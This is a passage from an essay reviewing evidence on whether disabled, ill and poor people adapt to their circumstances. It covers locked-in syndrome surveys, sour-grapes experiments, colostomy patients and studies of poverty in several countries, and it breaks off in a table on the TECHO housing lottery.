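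*Attitudes of healthcare professionals towards persons with disabilities*, a systematic review of research from 2015 to 2025, reports that health professionals often have unfavourable attitudes and misconceptions about disabled people, and that people who say they accept disabled patients can still show bias on indirect tests. *Health inequities among persons with disabilities* cites an American study in which 80.1 per cent of occupational and physical therapist assistants preferred to work with people without disabilities. Their jobs consist largely of helping disabled patients, so lack of contact can't explain this preference.

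Contact with disabled patients may even mislead doctors about how those patients live. A neurologist sees people in the week of their stroke and at appointments about what has gone wrong since, but seldom at home with friends. This is a guess about how doctors' expectations arise, and Iezzoni and colleagues did not test it.

### The survey of people with locked-in syndrome

People with *locked-in syndrome* can think clearly but are paralysed and cannot speak, usually because of a brainstem stroke. In the classic form, they communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Many healthy people doubt they would want to go on living like this. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* cites work by Jacob Gipson and colleagues in which 35.8 per cent of healthy people said they would want treatment withdrawn and 38.9 per cent were unsure.

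Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, wrote to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome. Respondents rated their lives from −5 to +5, where +5 was the best period of their life before the syndrome and −5 was the worst period they had ever had. Tying the scale to each person's own past makes it harder for them to rate their life as good only by the standards of their condition. Bruno and colleagues counted anyone who gave a rating of 0 or above as happy.

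By that standard, 47 of the 65 people with usable answers were happy, with a median score of +3, and 18 were unhappy, with a median of −4. A score of +3 is four fifths of the way from the worst time in a person's life to the best, and −4 is one tenth of the way. Few people seem to have rated their lives near the middle, so an average would have described hardly any of them.

The survey is weaker evidence about locked-in people in general. Of the 168 people invited, 77 did not reply and 26 gave incomplete answers. The share of those invited who were happy could therefore be anywhere from 28 per cent, if all the missing people were unhappy, to 89 per cent, if they were all happy. Bruno and colleagues think most of the biases made the results too positive. People who skipped the quality-of-life questions were in more pain and had less education than those who answered. Everyone also needed a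 helper to fill in the form, and it is probably hard to tell the person who looks after you that you are miserable.

Many respondents were also less disabled than outsiders imagine. They had lived with the syndrome for a median of eight years, and 55 per cent had recovered some speech and 70 per cent some movement in their limbs. Respondents were more likely to be happy if they had recovered speech, were not anxious or had lived with the syndrome for longer.

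Bruno and colleagues raise two possible reasons why happier people might be more common among the long-term patients: people adapt, or unhappy patients die sooner. Once patients are medically stable, though, more than 80 per cent survive for ten years, which limits how much deaths can explain. If 50 of 100 patients were happy, nobody's happiness changed, and the only deaths within ten years were 20 unhappy patients, the happy share would rise from 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent. Unhappy people may also leave the association or stop answering letters, and nothing in the survey limits how much those losses could explain.

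*Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, a scoping review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), also reports that earlier studies found these patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives tend to assume.

Only half of the happy respondents wanted doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, compared with 14 per cent of the unhappy ones. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates the happiness ratings. Some people may have called themselves happy without finding life worth prolonging, while others may have enjoyed their lives but feared that a cardiac arrest would also leave them with brain damage. Euthanasia was illegal in France, and only four of the 59 people who answered a question about it wanted it.

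Bruno and colleagues recommend telling newly locked-in patients that they have a considerable chance of a happy life, and suggesting that they wait perhaps a year before deciding whether to end their lives. That seems reasonable even on more pessimistic readings of the data, provided that nobody promises a patient happiness.

### The Australian trajectories

Hashmi and colleagues argue that the disability paradox does not hold in Australia. They followed 3,724 people who reported a disability in a national survey in 2011, tracking their health-related quality of life until 2021. They used a statistical model to group people by how their quality of life changed over that time. It stayed high for 33 per cent, started at a moderate level and improved for 18.9 per cent, declined for 11.6 per cent, and stayed low for 36.5 per cent.

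The differences between the low and high groups were unsurprising. Psychosocial disability multiplied the relative risk of being in the low group rather than the high group by 6.1, physical disability by 3.5, and sensory disability by 1.5. The relative risk for people in the richest fifth was about a third of that for the poorest. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that there is no paradox, because some disabled people fare better than others for reasons that researchers can identify.

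This is close to what Koch said, and it is a fair reply to the view that disabled people are all mysteriously cheerful. But the study didn't ask any outsiders, so it could not test whether they underestimate how disabled people rate their lives. Its measure of quality of life, the SF-6D, combines answers about physical functioning, limits on daily roles, social functioning, pain, mental health and energy, rather than asking people to rate their lives. A woman who uses a wheelchair loses points for physical functioning however much she likes her life, so lower scores for people with worse disabilities are partly built into the measure.

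Many people in the high group also stopped being disabled. In any year, someone in that group with one disability had a 34 per cent chance of reporting none the next year, compared with 11 per cent in the low group. Hashmi and colleagues had no measure of severity either, so the high group may include many people whose condition was mild or temporary.

They contrast their result with a 2022 Dutch study that measured subjective well-being in older people whose functioning was declining. In that study, the paradox held for life satisfaction and depressed mood but not for positive mood. Someone can be satisfied with their life and free of depression, yet have fewer pleasant moments than before. Riis and colleagues found no such shortage of positive emotions among dialysis patients, but most of their patients were younger.

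### Barnes on adaptive preferences

In *Thoughts on Koch's Postulates* (Ubel, 2005), the physician and researcher Peter Ubel recalls presenting evidence that people with chronic illness and disabilities are largely happy. A senior colleague congratulated him on showing how deeply in denial these people were. No result could have changed the colleague's mind, because he would also have taken reports of misery as confirmation of his view.

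The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that nobody should dismiss what disabled people say about their lives without independent evidence that disability makes life worse. Her argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is the best-known reply to critics who explain this testimony as adaptive preference. These critics often say that disabled people, like the fox with the grapes, have learned to prefer a worse option because they cannot have a better one. This assumes that life with a disability is worse, which is the question the testimony was supposed to help answer. A critic who discards the testimony because disability is bad, and then finds no good evidence to the contrary, has argued in a circle.

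She holds, of physical disabilities only, that disability is a "mere difference", which can be good, bad or indifferent for someone depending on what it comes with. The encyclopedia entry adds that any test for distorted preferences should apply equally to other large changes. People who have children or emigrate also change their goals to suit their new lives, and few philosophers dismiss their contentment as denial.

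Barnes's argument seems decisive against the senior colleague, but it is weaker against people who accept the testimony and still think that something has been lost. The philosopher Dan Brock held that serious disabilities can shut people out of valuable activities and leave them fewer choices, even when they are happy. Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman replied that the important goods come in many forms. In their view, a blind person can get as much from music as a sighted person gets from music and painting together, and most people have more ways of enjoying themselves than they could ever use.

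Whether a disability deprives someone of a good depends on how broadly the good is described. A blind person misses out on "seeing paintings" but can still have "aesthetic experience". Martha Nussbaum changed her list of goods for this reason. It once included the use of all five senses, which implied that no deaf or blind person could flourish. Since about 2000 it has referred more generally to being able to use the senses. According to the encyclopedia entry, nobody has a principled way to choose the right level of description.

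A related worry, which doesn't depend on that choice, is that a rating of life today doesn't measure how easily that life could get worse. Suppose one woman has five ways of getting out to see friends and another has two. Both see their friends as often as they like, and both rate their lives at 8. Neither rating is wrong, but if each woman lost two of these ways, only the first could still go out. Wasserman and Asch, who are sceptical of the view that disability is harmful, allow that disabled people may be less secure in this way.

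Ubel describes losing something he loved without becoming unhappy. For six to nine months, a strain injury in both arms kept him from playing the piano, which had been a passion for some 30 years. He read, listened to music and learned to dictate his papers, and he thought his life was "just as good as ever". When his hands healed, he practised more passionately than before. He is sure that his life would have been no worse if he had never played again, but he is just as sure that learning a Liszt sonata improved it.

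Taken literally, those two claims conflict, because if his life was better with the sonata, it would have been worse without it. They are consistent if "diminished" means worse than his life was during the injury. Philosophers usually count something as a harm if it leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, even if they are still doing well. People who say their life is good are seldom comparing it with the life they would otherwise have had, so they can credibly report a loss as well. Sarah, a former doctor with multiple sclerosis whom Hoppe interviewed in Dublin, spends most of the day in bed and says she is pleased with her life. She also says she used to like going out for meals but no longer does, because someone has to feed her.

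Barnes would still want evidence that the disability leaves people worse off overall, and that evidence is mixed. Ubel says most of his patients are very clear that they want better health and function. But the patients Riis and colleagues studied were also confident they would have been much happier without kidney disease, and they seem to have been wrong, at least about their mood. Wanting a cure doesn't prove that life without the condition would feel better, though people may want one for other reasons, such as being able to work or travel.

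### Impairment, pain, poverty and exclusion

Even if disabled people are worse off on average, the impairment itself may not be the main cause. Philosophers who defend the "mere difference" view usually ask how disabled people would fare without *ableism*, meaning discrimination against them and arrangements that shut them out. No society is free of ableism, so the answer involves a good deal of speculation. Hiller thinks the studies suggest that ableism doesn't explain all of the difference in self-rated well-being.

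Pain is one reason to think he is right, since better laws and buildings wouldn't remove it. Hoppe warns that scholars who blamed society for disability ended up ignoring pain and fatigue. Asch and Wasserman limit their more favourable claims to stable conditions, such as many forms of blindness, that don't cause significant pain, get worse or shorten life. Someone with a painful, progressive disease can accept their claims about blindness and still want a cure for the disease.

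Separating these causes with survey data is hard. Suppose life satisfaction averages 7.5 among non-disabled people and 6.0 among people with spinal injuries. Pain accounts for 0.6 of the gap, low income for 0.4, inaccessible buildings for 0.3 and being unable to walk for the remaining 0.2. A philosopher asking whether paralysis is bad in itself would want the 0.2. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing road accidents would want the full 1.5, because the accidents also cause the pain and the job losses. A city deciding whether to install lifts would want the 0.3, plus whatever part of the 0.4 arose because people couldn't get into offices.

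The Australian figures on income are similarly ambiguous. Poor disabled people were much more likely to be in the low group, but poverty may have worsened their health, or poor health may have kept them from earning. Hashmi and colleagues measured both income and disability in 2011, often long after the disability began, so they can't tell which came first.

A person's overall rating of their life can also hide a fixable problem. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients had pain that affected their sleep, thinking and quality of life. Most did not tell clinical staff about it. Eighteen were receiving treatment, which they described as moderately effective, and 14 were willing to try something else, such as hypnosis or meditation. Doctors have no reason to disbelieve a locked-in patient who says life is good, but they should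 still ask about pain.

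## Giving up wants that cannot be met

The woman with the spinal injury once hoped for a flat of her own, then decided that it would have been lonely anyway. Barnes warns against assuming that contented disabled people have generally done this, but some people, disabled or not, do give up wants they cannot meet. First, the woman finds that she cannot get a flat, perhaps because none she can afford has a lift. She judges that this will not change. She then values having a flat less, or living with her parents more, or both. Her distress falls because she no longer feels shut out of anything worth having.

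The process can stop or go wrong at any of these steps. If she thinks the council may yet build accessible flats, she may want one more than ever. She may go on valuing a flat but be happy without it, as Sen observed. Or she may wrongly believe that she wouldn't enjoy a flat, when she would love having one. Psychologists have tested most of these steps, though usually with losses much smaller than hers.

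### False feedback on a test

Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, ran six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In most of them, people took a practice round of a cognitive test and then received made-up results, which put a random half in the bottom 20 per cent and the other half in the top 20 per cent (Sjåstad, *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, Scientific American). They then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy they would be to finish in the top 10 per cent on the real test. People who thought they had failed the practice round predicted less happiness.

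Everyone then got a top score on the real test. The people who had supposedly failed were just as happy as the others, and much happier than they had predicted. Before learning their top score, they had also said that their performance had nothing to do with who they were or with their future success.

The second measurement helps show whether people who talk down what they failed to get have really stopped caring about it. Suppose one person, after an early failure, predicts that her enjoyment of a top score would be a 6, while another person predicts an 8, and both report an 8 after getting the top score. The failure lowered the first person's forecast by two points but did not lower her enjoyment. If she had really stopped caring about the test, the top score should have pleased her less.

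Surprise might complicate this, because someone who expects to come near the bottom but finishes near the top is more surprised than someone who has done well all along. The extra surprise may have added to happiness, which could have offset a real loss of interest. People with a strong drive to achieve were an exception to the effect and correctly predicted that a big improvement would make them happy.

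If the woman's view of flats is like these forecasts, her calm may be perfectly real even though her opinion of flats is wrong. A housing officer who asked how she felt would get a good answer, but one who asked whether she would enjoy a flat would get a bad one. A desire theorist would also have to recount, because if the three wants she dropped were only hidden, she still has four wants met out of ten rather than four out of seven. (Enjoying something when it arrives doesn't prove that one wanted it, of course. People enjoy surprise presents.)

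Findings about test scores may not apply to someone who gave up on a flat three years ago, though. These participants had little time to find anything else to care about, whereas that person may have built a life around other things, which can be sensible. Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* describes a review of 235 studies which concluded that adjusting one's goals when they meet obstacles is often more beneficial than persisting.

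### Final and changeable choices

In 1759 Adam Smith wrote that people sooner or later "accommodate themselves to whatever becomes their permanent situation". Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, tested whether permanence itself causes this adjustment. They taught 64 Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints and had to give one up. Some could swap the prints within the next few days, while others could not change their decision.

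Over those days, students whose choice was final came to prefer the print they had kept more strongly than students who could still swap. Only one student asked to swap, and Gilbert and Ebert left that student out of the analysis. Another group, asked to predict their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference.

The students knew the rules before they chose, so those with only one chance may simply have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment in which 60 students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. Only afterwards did they learn whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students with a final choice ranked their poster 0.71 places higher on average. The 15 who could exchange theirs ranked it 0.07 places lower. (The remaining students made predictions,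 and again foresaw no difference.)

The groups were tiny, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66 per cent said they would rather be in the group that could exchange. Most people seem to want to keep their options open, and if the difference is real, doing so leaves them less pleased with what they have.

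### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Students choosing a poster give something up voluntarily, but Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons studied restrictions that other people impose. Psychologists had good evidence for two contradictory expectations about how people would respond. One was that people would rationalise a restriction, finding reasons to think well of it. In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) found that people adjusted how desirable they considered political outcomes that they weren't responsible for. The other was *reactance*, in which people resent a restriction and value the forbidden thing more.

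Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people come to accept a restriction when it is certain but resist it when it might not happen. They told 76 students that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the government had decided on lower limits, which would definitely come into force. Others read that the limits would come into force if a majority of officials voted for them, as they probably would. Compared with students who read only about the experts, those told the limits were certain liked them more, and those told they were probable liked them less. The differences came from students who drove often and so had something to lose.

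A law might look better simply because it is certain to pass. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 American adults how important using a phone while driving was to them, after telling some of them about a planned ban. The information concerned the United States for half of the participants and India for the other half. Participants rated using the phone as less important when told that an American ban was certain, and as more important when told that it had even a small chance of failing. The same news about India had neither effect, although it contained the same hints about whether such bans were a good idea.

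So the woman's belief that a flat is out of the question may matter more than her actual chance of getting one. A 5 per cent chance could be enough for her to go on wanting it, or even to want it more. Laurin and colleagues speculated that this partly explained the uprisings then spreading through the Middle East, as people who saw similar regimes fall stopped regarding their own as permanent. They also doubted that people would rationalise every restriction they were certain to face, such as a government announcing that it would arrange all marriages from now on.

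For *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin later surveyed people just before and after real changes took effect. San Franciscans who answered just after a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect saw it as less of a nuisance than those who answered just before. In Ontario, 248 smokers said how much of their smoking they did in various places, including some where a new law was about to ban it. Those who answered again after the ban remembered having smoked less in the banned places than they had originally said. Those who answered again just before the ban gave much the same figures as the first time.

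Some of the smokers may only have been reluctant to admit to what was now against the law. But if they really remembered giving up less than they had, this is a problem for the then-test and other methods that use memory to detect response shift, because people who make a loss bearable by playing down what they had will remember having had less to lose.

People may also come to like a policy because it turns out better than they feared. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* describes how Laurin tried to rule out this explanation by surveying 621 Americans around Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Attitudes to his presidency became more favourable within days of its start, whether or not people said they had learned something that changed their opinion. Even people who viewed his presidency negatively became slightly more positive about it.

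A more recent project suggests that acceptance need not involve devaluing anything. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Robert Böhm examined surveys about smoking bans, seatbelt laws and speed limits, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025). They also asked people in Britain and Germany about measures such as a meat tax, telling half of them that the measure was about to begin and half that it had been in place for a year. *Understanding and reducing opposition to system-level policies* reports 49,674 survey respondents and 4,629 people in six preregistered experiments, much larger samples than in the earlier studies.

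People objected more to rules that had not yet taken effect. Granulo and colleagues found that this was partly because people focus on their personal losses before a change and on its benefits to society afterwards. Someone who has stopped thinking about cheap steak may still like it as much as ever. Likewise, the woman might not have thought about flats for months and still have the same opinion of them.

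### Hope of reversal after bowel surgery

In *Happily Hopeless*, the best-known study of a serious loss, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed patients at the University of Michigan who had just had a colostomy or an ileostomy. In these operations, surgeons bring the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reconnect the bowel later. Whether they can depends mostly on anatomy, so patients whose operation was reversible should not have differed much from those whose operation was permanent in temperament or in how well they cope.

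Of the 71 patients who returned the first questionnaire and knew their prospects, 41 said that their operation was reversible and 30 that it was permanent. They rated their lives one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. Smith and colleagues used a life satisfaction scale from 1 to 7 and a ladder from 0 to 10, on which the top rung was the best possible life for that person. Only 33 patients gave usable answers at both one week and six months:

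| | Life satisfaction, one week | Life satisfaction, six months | Ladder, one week | Ladder, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent (19 patients) | 4.02 | 4.52 | 5.32 | 6.89 |
| Reversible (14 patients) | 4.62 | 3.95 | 5.50 | 5.29 |

The patients with no hope of reversal became more satisfied, while those who could hope did not. Symptoms don't explain the difference, because both groups had similar trouble with things like leaking bags, and both grew more bothered by it over time. Smith and colleagues suggest that accepting a loss hurts, so people put it off while they think they may not have to. Patients with hope may also keep comparing their present life with a better one.

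Disappointment may have lowered the ratings of patients with reversible operations more than hope did. By six months, 13 of these patients had already had the bowel reconnected, and Smith and colleagues excluded their scores from that point. The other 14 were still waiting, and some may have expected to be back to normal by then and had setbacks. The 13 had started with similar ratings to those who stayed in the analysis, but that can't rule out disappointment that came later.

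The permanent group also included many more people with cancer, 18 of 30 compared with 7 of 41. Their mood might have improved over six months because they were still alive. Smith and colleagues adjusted for the reason for surgery, but with so few patients the adjustment cannot rule this out. *Psychosocial effects and quality of life after stoma surgery* (2026), a review of patients' own accounts, reports that some people saw the bag as something they had to live with in order to survive, and said that this view had helped them accept it. That fits the idea that people come to terms with what they cannot change, but it also suggests that some of them felt lucky to have survived.

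Recalibration is also a concern, because the top of the ladder is different for the two groups. The best possible life for someone with a permanent colostomy includes the bag, while a patient awaiting reversal can imagine being rid of it. If the permanent patients' lives had not improved at all, but their idea of the best life open to them had gradually fallen from 10 to 7.7 on the original scale, their average rating would still have risen from 5.3 to 6.9. Repeated mood samples, like those from the dialysis patients, would have helped, but Smith and colleagues had none. They accept that the patients with reversible colostomies might have shown an improvement in mood.

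People with permanent losses do not always recover this quickly either. In two studies, Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2012), a team that included three of the same researchers, found that people with new disabilities expected to improve but later reported little improvement.

If hope lowers contentment, people who are better off can report lower life satisfaction. Almost anyone would choose the reversible operation, yet after six months the patients who had it would rate their lives as worse. They might in fact feel worse, so a nurse deciding whom to visit would be right to take their answers seriously. But a surgeon would be clearly wrong to use the same answers to decide which operation was better for patients. Smith and colleagues say that doctors should probably not recommend permanent operations where temporary ones are possible.

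They draw the narrower lesson about prognosis that doctors who encourage unrealistic hopes may be delaying their patients' recovery. This is only a reason to avoid false hope. Taking away a realistic hope might make a patient more content, but it might also stop her asking about the operation that would restore her bowel. Conversely, satisfaction can fall because someone's prospects have improved, as it did among Nussbaum's villagers in Andhra Pradesh.

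### Objections to the laboratory evidence

Psychologists have studied this kind of change in liking since 1956, mostly with the *free-choice paradigm*. People rank a set of items, choose between two of them and rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. The standard explanation was *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts. A person who has turned down a good art print can relieve that discomfort by deciding that the print wasn't so good.

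Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that this pattern can appear even if nobody's tastes change. Suppose that 100 people rank one print 7th and another 9th. Of these, 75 prefer the first print, but 25 prefer the second and ranked the two carelessly. Everyone chooses the print they prefer and then ranks the prints again, this time correctly. The 75 give the same ranks as before, while the 25 move their chosen print up two places and the rejected one down two, a total shift of four places in favor of the chosen print. The average shift across all 100 people is one place, and a researcher would conclude that choosing had changed their preferences.

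Leaving out the 25 people who went against their first ranking, as many researchers did, doesn't solve the problem, because a comparison group that makes no choice still includes such people, whose corrections lower its average by one place. Chen and Risen also had people rank the items twice before choosing. The chosen and rejected items still moved apart between the two rankings, which the later choice cannot have caused.

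*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem was mathematically wrong as stated, although a restricted version holds. The practical concern remained, and researchers began designing experiments to avoid the problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 such experiments with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and there was no evidence that publication bias explained it. Choosing therefore seems to change what people like by a modest amount.

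The objection does little to weaken the poster experiment, whose weakness is its small sample. After everyone had chosen a poster, Gilbert and Ebert decided at random who could exchange theirs, so careless first rankings should have affected both groups about equally.

Another classic dissonance experiment has replicated less well. In the *induced-compliance* paradigm, people write an essay against their own opinion. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel they freely agreed to write it will shift their opinion towards the essay more than those who feel they had to. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories and found no significant difference between the two groups. They also found that people who argued against their own view shifted more than people who wrote a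 neutral essay, but thinking up arguments for the other side might have been enough to cause this shift.

This failure makes dissonance a less secure explanation for sour grapes. It has little bearing on whether sour grapes exist, because the essay writers had not lost anything they wanted. The experiments closest to the fable are those on failure feedback and on certain restrictions, and neither depends on the free-choice design. They show fairly convincingly that people devalue small things they think they can't have. The evidence for large losses over several years is much weaker and depends heavily on a few dozen bowel patients.

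### Young people who reject higher education

Outside a laboratory, it is hard even to tell whether someone has stopped wanting something because they could not have it. In 2006 the education researchers Michael Watts and David Bridges published a study of young people in the east of England who were not going on to higher education. British policymakers often attributed such decisions to low aspirations. Watts and Bridges argued that these young people could have different aspirations, and good reasons for pursuing them without a degree.

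Suppose two 18-year-olds both say that university is a waste of money. One repairs motorcycles, wants his own workshop and has compared what mechanics and graduates earn. The other wanted to study law until a teacher told her that she would never get in. They may be equally content, and an interviewer may well hear the same reasons from both, because the would-be lawyer has had reason to collect arguments against going. Colburn would ask whether her preference has an explanation that she necessarily cannot see. If it does, she could hardly tell the interviewer about it.

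Graduates can't get back the three years or the fees, so by Gilbert and Ebert's reasoning they too have a motive to think well of their degrees. An interviewer who discounts the mechanic's satisfaction with his choice should be ready to discount theirs as well.

The experiments suggest a better test than an interview, which is to remove the obstacle and see whether the opinion changes. Suppose a university offers both of them a place. If the would-be lawyer starts to speak well of degrees before she has learned anything new about them, her earlier opinion probably depended on her chances. If the mechanic turns the place down, his refusal looks more like a considered choice. The university has to charge its usual fees, since someone who accepts a free place may have objected only to the fees. A second refusal from the would-be lawyer would be hard to interpret, because she might have come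 to prefer another career, or she might still believe the teacher and expect to fail.

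## Adaptation to poverty and subordination

Most of the people Sen and Nussbaum had in mind have been poor or subordinate for decades, which no experiment on students can reproduce. A woman who has fetched water from a river since childhood may no longer want a tap, or she may want one but think of it as a luxury. She may also be satisfied with her life, whether or not she wants a tap. Sen describes these changes as happening together in people who have long been deprived, but one can happen without the others.

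### What poor South Africans consider essential

If poverty shrinks people's idea of what a person needs, those who live in shacks should leave housing off a list of necessities, or say that very basic housing is enough. *Core Poverty, Vagueness and Adaptation* (Clark and Qizilbash, 2007) uses a survey that allows a rough check of this. (This is David Clark, not the Andrew Clark of the German panel studies.) In June and July 2001, interviewers questioned 941 adults in a township near Mossel Bay, in the small town of Murraysburg and its surrounding farms, and in Khubus, an isolated village on the Namibian border.

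The interviewers first asked people to name the bare essentials of life, without offering examples, and reminded them that these could be things they had or things they lacked. People scored each essential out of ten and said how much of it a person needs to "get by" and to "live well". The interviewers then brought up housing, education, jobs and health, and asked people to accept or reject each one and set a minimum. Someone who never mentions schooling but calls it essential when asked probably still values it, and may just not think of it as something she could have.

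In the published version, Clark and Qizilbash (2008) report that their initial analysis found no conclusive evidence that people had adapted to their living conditions. A companion paper, *Core Poverty, Basic Capabilities and Vagueness* (2005), found some evidence of adaptation, but people who were not deprived of something also endorsed very low minimums for it. Someone in a brick house who says that a person can get by in a shack has not resigned himself to living in one, and may have taken "get by" literally. Someone living in a shack who gives the same answer may know from experience that it is possible and still think it a bad way to live.

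All three places were fairly poor, though. If a whole community had low standards, its better-housed members would share them, and comparing neighbours would not reveal them. So the survey is evidence against the idea that people stop seeing what they personally lack as a need, but it provides little evidence about standards that everyone around them holds.

### Falling incomes and spells of poverty

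Suppose three Britons each have an income of £15,000 a year. Anna has had that income for ten years, Ben's has risen from £8,000, and Carol's has fallen from £25,000. If people adapt completely to a new income, all three should be equally satisfied with it. If they still compare it with their old income, Ben should be the most satisfied and Carol the least.

*One man's rags are another man's riches* (Burchardt, 2004) makes comparisons like this using ten years of data from the British Household Panel Survey, adjusting for changes in family size and disability. Over the longer periods, people like Carol were less satisfied than people like Anna, while people like Ben were no more satisfied than Anna. Burchardt concludes that people adapt to rising incomes but less so to falling ones. Surprisingly, in the year-on-year results, people whose income had just risen were also less satisfied than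 those whose income had stayed the same. This is a guess, but some of them may have been working longer hours for the money.

Burchardt also argues that this makes satisfaction a flawed basis for judging inequality, since Ben's answer doesn't reflect his lean years. It does leave them out, but it is a valid answer to the question he was asked, which was about his current finances. It would be a mistake to treat it as his assessment of the whole decade.

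*Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) examined life satisfaction among almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. People were less satisfied when they were poor, and the deeper their poverty, the less satisfied they were. Those who stayed poor showed little sign of getting used to it. Clark and his colleagues found no cause of becoming poor that explained this, so it does not seem to be just a lasting effect of unemployment.

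Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015) warn in *The Half-Life of Happiness* that something else may have changed in these people's lives at the same time. Someone who becomes depressed, for instance, may work less, fall into poverty and be dissatisfied for as long as the depression lasts. Some of the dissatisfaction would then come from the depression, not the poverty.

The larger problem is that neither study really covers the people Sen described. Both are about a rich country, and both measure adaptation using people whose incomes changed. For a German who was poor in all 28 years, there is no earlier period without poverty to compare against. If she had come to terms with poverty as a child, a method that compares people with their own usual level of satisfaction would attribute her contentment to temperament. Burchardt uses people with a steady low income as the baseline for judging everyone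 else. These studies are good evidence that people who *become* poor continue to mind being poor, but they leave open whether people who were born poor ever minded it.

### Satisfaction in Calcutta

*Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (Biswas-Diener and Diener, 2001) reports interviews with 83 people in Calcutta, among the poorest in India, who lived in slum housing, on the street, or in brothels where they were sex workers. A 2012 blog post, *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta*, reproduces some of their average ratings from Martin Seligman's book *Authentic Happiness*, on a scale from 1 to 3 where 2 is neutral.

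| Satisfaction with | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Own morality | 2.56 |
| Food | 2.55 |
| Family | 2.50 |
| Friends | 2.40 |
| Income | 2.12 |
| Life as a whole | 1.93 |
| Life as a whole, Calcutta University students | 2.43 |

People were most satisfied with their own morality and their food, and least satisfied with their income, though they rated even that slightly above neutral. They rated their lives as a whole lower than any specific area of life. Writers who cite this study as proof that the poor are happy tend to quote the ratings for specific areas. The overall rating is half a point below the students', on a scale that spans only two points, so something about these people's circumstances was lowering their satisfaction.

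The food rating looks most like Sen's small mercies. *How can the slumdwellers, prostitutes and homeless people of the poorest place*, another post on the same blog, quotes more of the study, in which seventy-three of the respondents also recalled good and bad events from their lives. Twenty mentioned poor health, ten mentioned a friend or relative who had died in the past year, and one of the bad memories was "I did not eat yesterday". It would be worrying if the people who went hungry also said they were satisfied with their food, but the averages cannot show whether they did. Some people may also have rated how much they enjoy their meals rather than how often they get them.

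Biswas-Diener and Diener think these ratings surprise outsiders because they focus on poverty and forget that poor people also have families, friends and religion. This is the focusing illusion again. It explains the good ratings for family and friends quite well, but not why people would be satisfied with an income that sometimes leaves them without food, if they really were satisfied.

Biswas-Diener and Diener's later study, *The Subjective Well-Being of the Homeless, and Lessons for Happiness*, compared 186 homeless people: pavement dwellers in Calcutta, homeless people in California, and residents of a tent camp in Portland, Oregon. Average life satisfaction was slightly negative in both American groups and positive in Calcutta. People were satisfied with the areas of life that concerned themselves but generally dissatisfied with the material ones. So deprivation did show up in their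 answers, as long as they were asked about it directly.

Biswas-Diener's *It's Bliss In Belgachia*, published in Outlook India, suggests that comparing homeless people in Calcutta and Fresno partly means comparing people who never had much with people who recently lost a great deal. Differences between the two cities therefore may not show that Indians adapt to homelessness and Americans don't. Mike, whom Biswas-Diener met in Fresno, was sleeping in an abandoned car. A year earlier he had owned twelve jewellery shops, but he had since lost his business, his marriage and contact with his children, and was facing criminal charges. He resembles Carol, whose income fell, except that he had lost nearly everything else as well. Kalpana, in Calcutta, lived on a strip of pavement with her husband and two surviving children.

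Kalpana's scores put her at "not unhappy", although two of her children had died of malnutrition. She complained that the police might evict her and worried about the coming monsoon. Anyone who took her overall score to mean that she accepted her situation would have learned otherwise by talking to her for a few minutes.

A taxi driver called Krishna told Biswas-Diener that he used to have a room but found it lonely and was afraid of thieves, so he now slept on the pavement with other drivers. His reasoning resembles that of the woman with the spinal injury, who decided that a flat would have been lonely anyway, but Krishna was judging a room he had lived in. He may still have been choosing between two bad options, since a safe room near his friends was presumably not available.

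### Better houses and fading satisfaction

Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga could go further than these studies because a lottery decided whose conditions improved. The charity TECHO was building prefabricated houses for the worst-housed families in slums in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. It could not afford one for every eligible family, so it chose among them at random. Each house measured 18 square metres and cost less than US$1,000, of which the family paid a tenth. The houses had no bathroom, kitchen or running water, but they had a raised floor, insulated walls and a sound roof. Many of the families had been living on bare earth with walls of cardboard or plastic.

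TECHO served some settlements earlier than others, and survey firms then visited all the settlements in each country at about the same time. Families offered a house in the later settlements had had about 16 months in which to get used to it, and those in the earlier ones about 24. These are the percentages who said they were satisfied or very satisfied, followed by what the interviewers saw for themselves:

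| | Not offered a house | Offered one, about 16 months | Offered one, about 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with quality of life | 53 | 73 | 61 |
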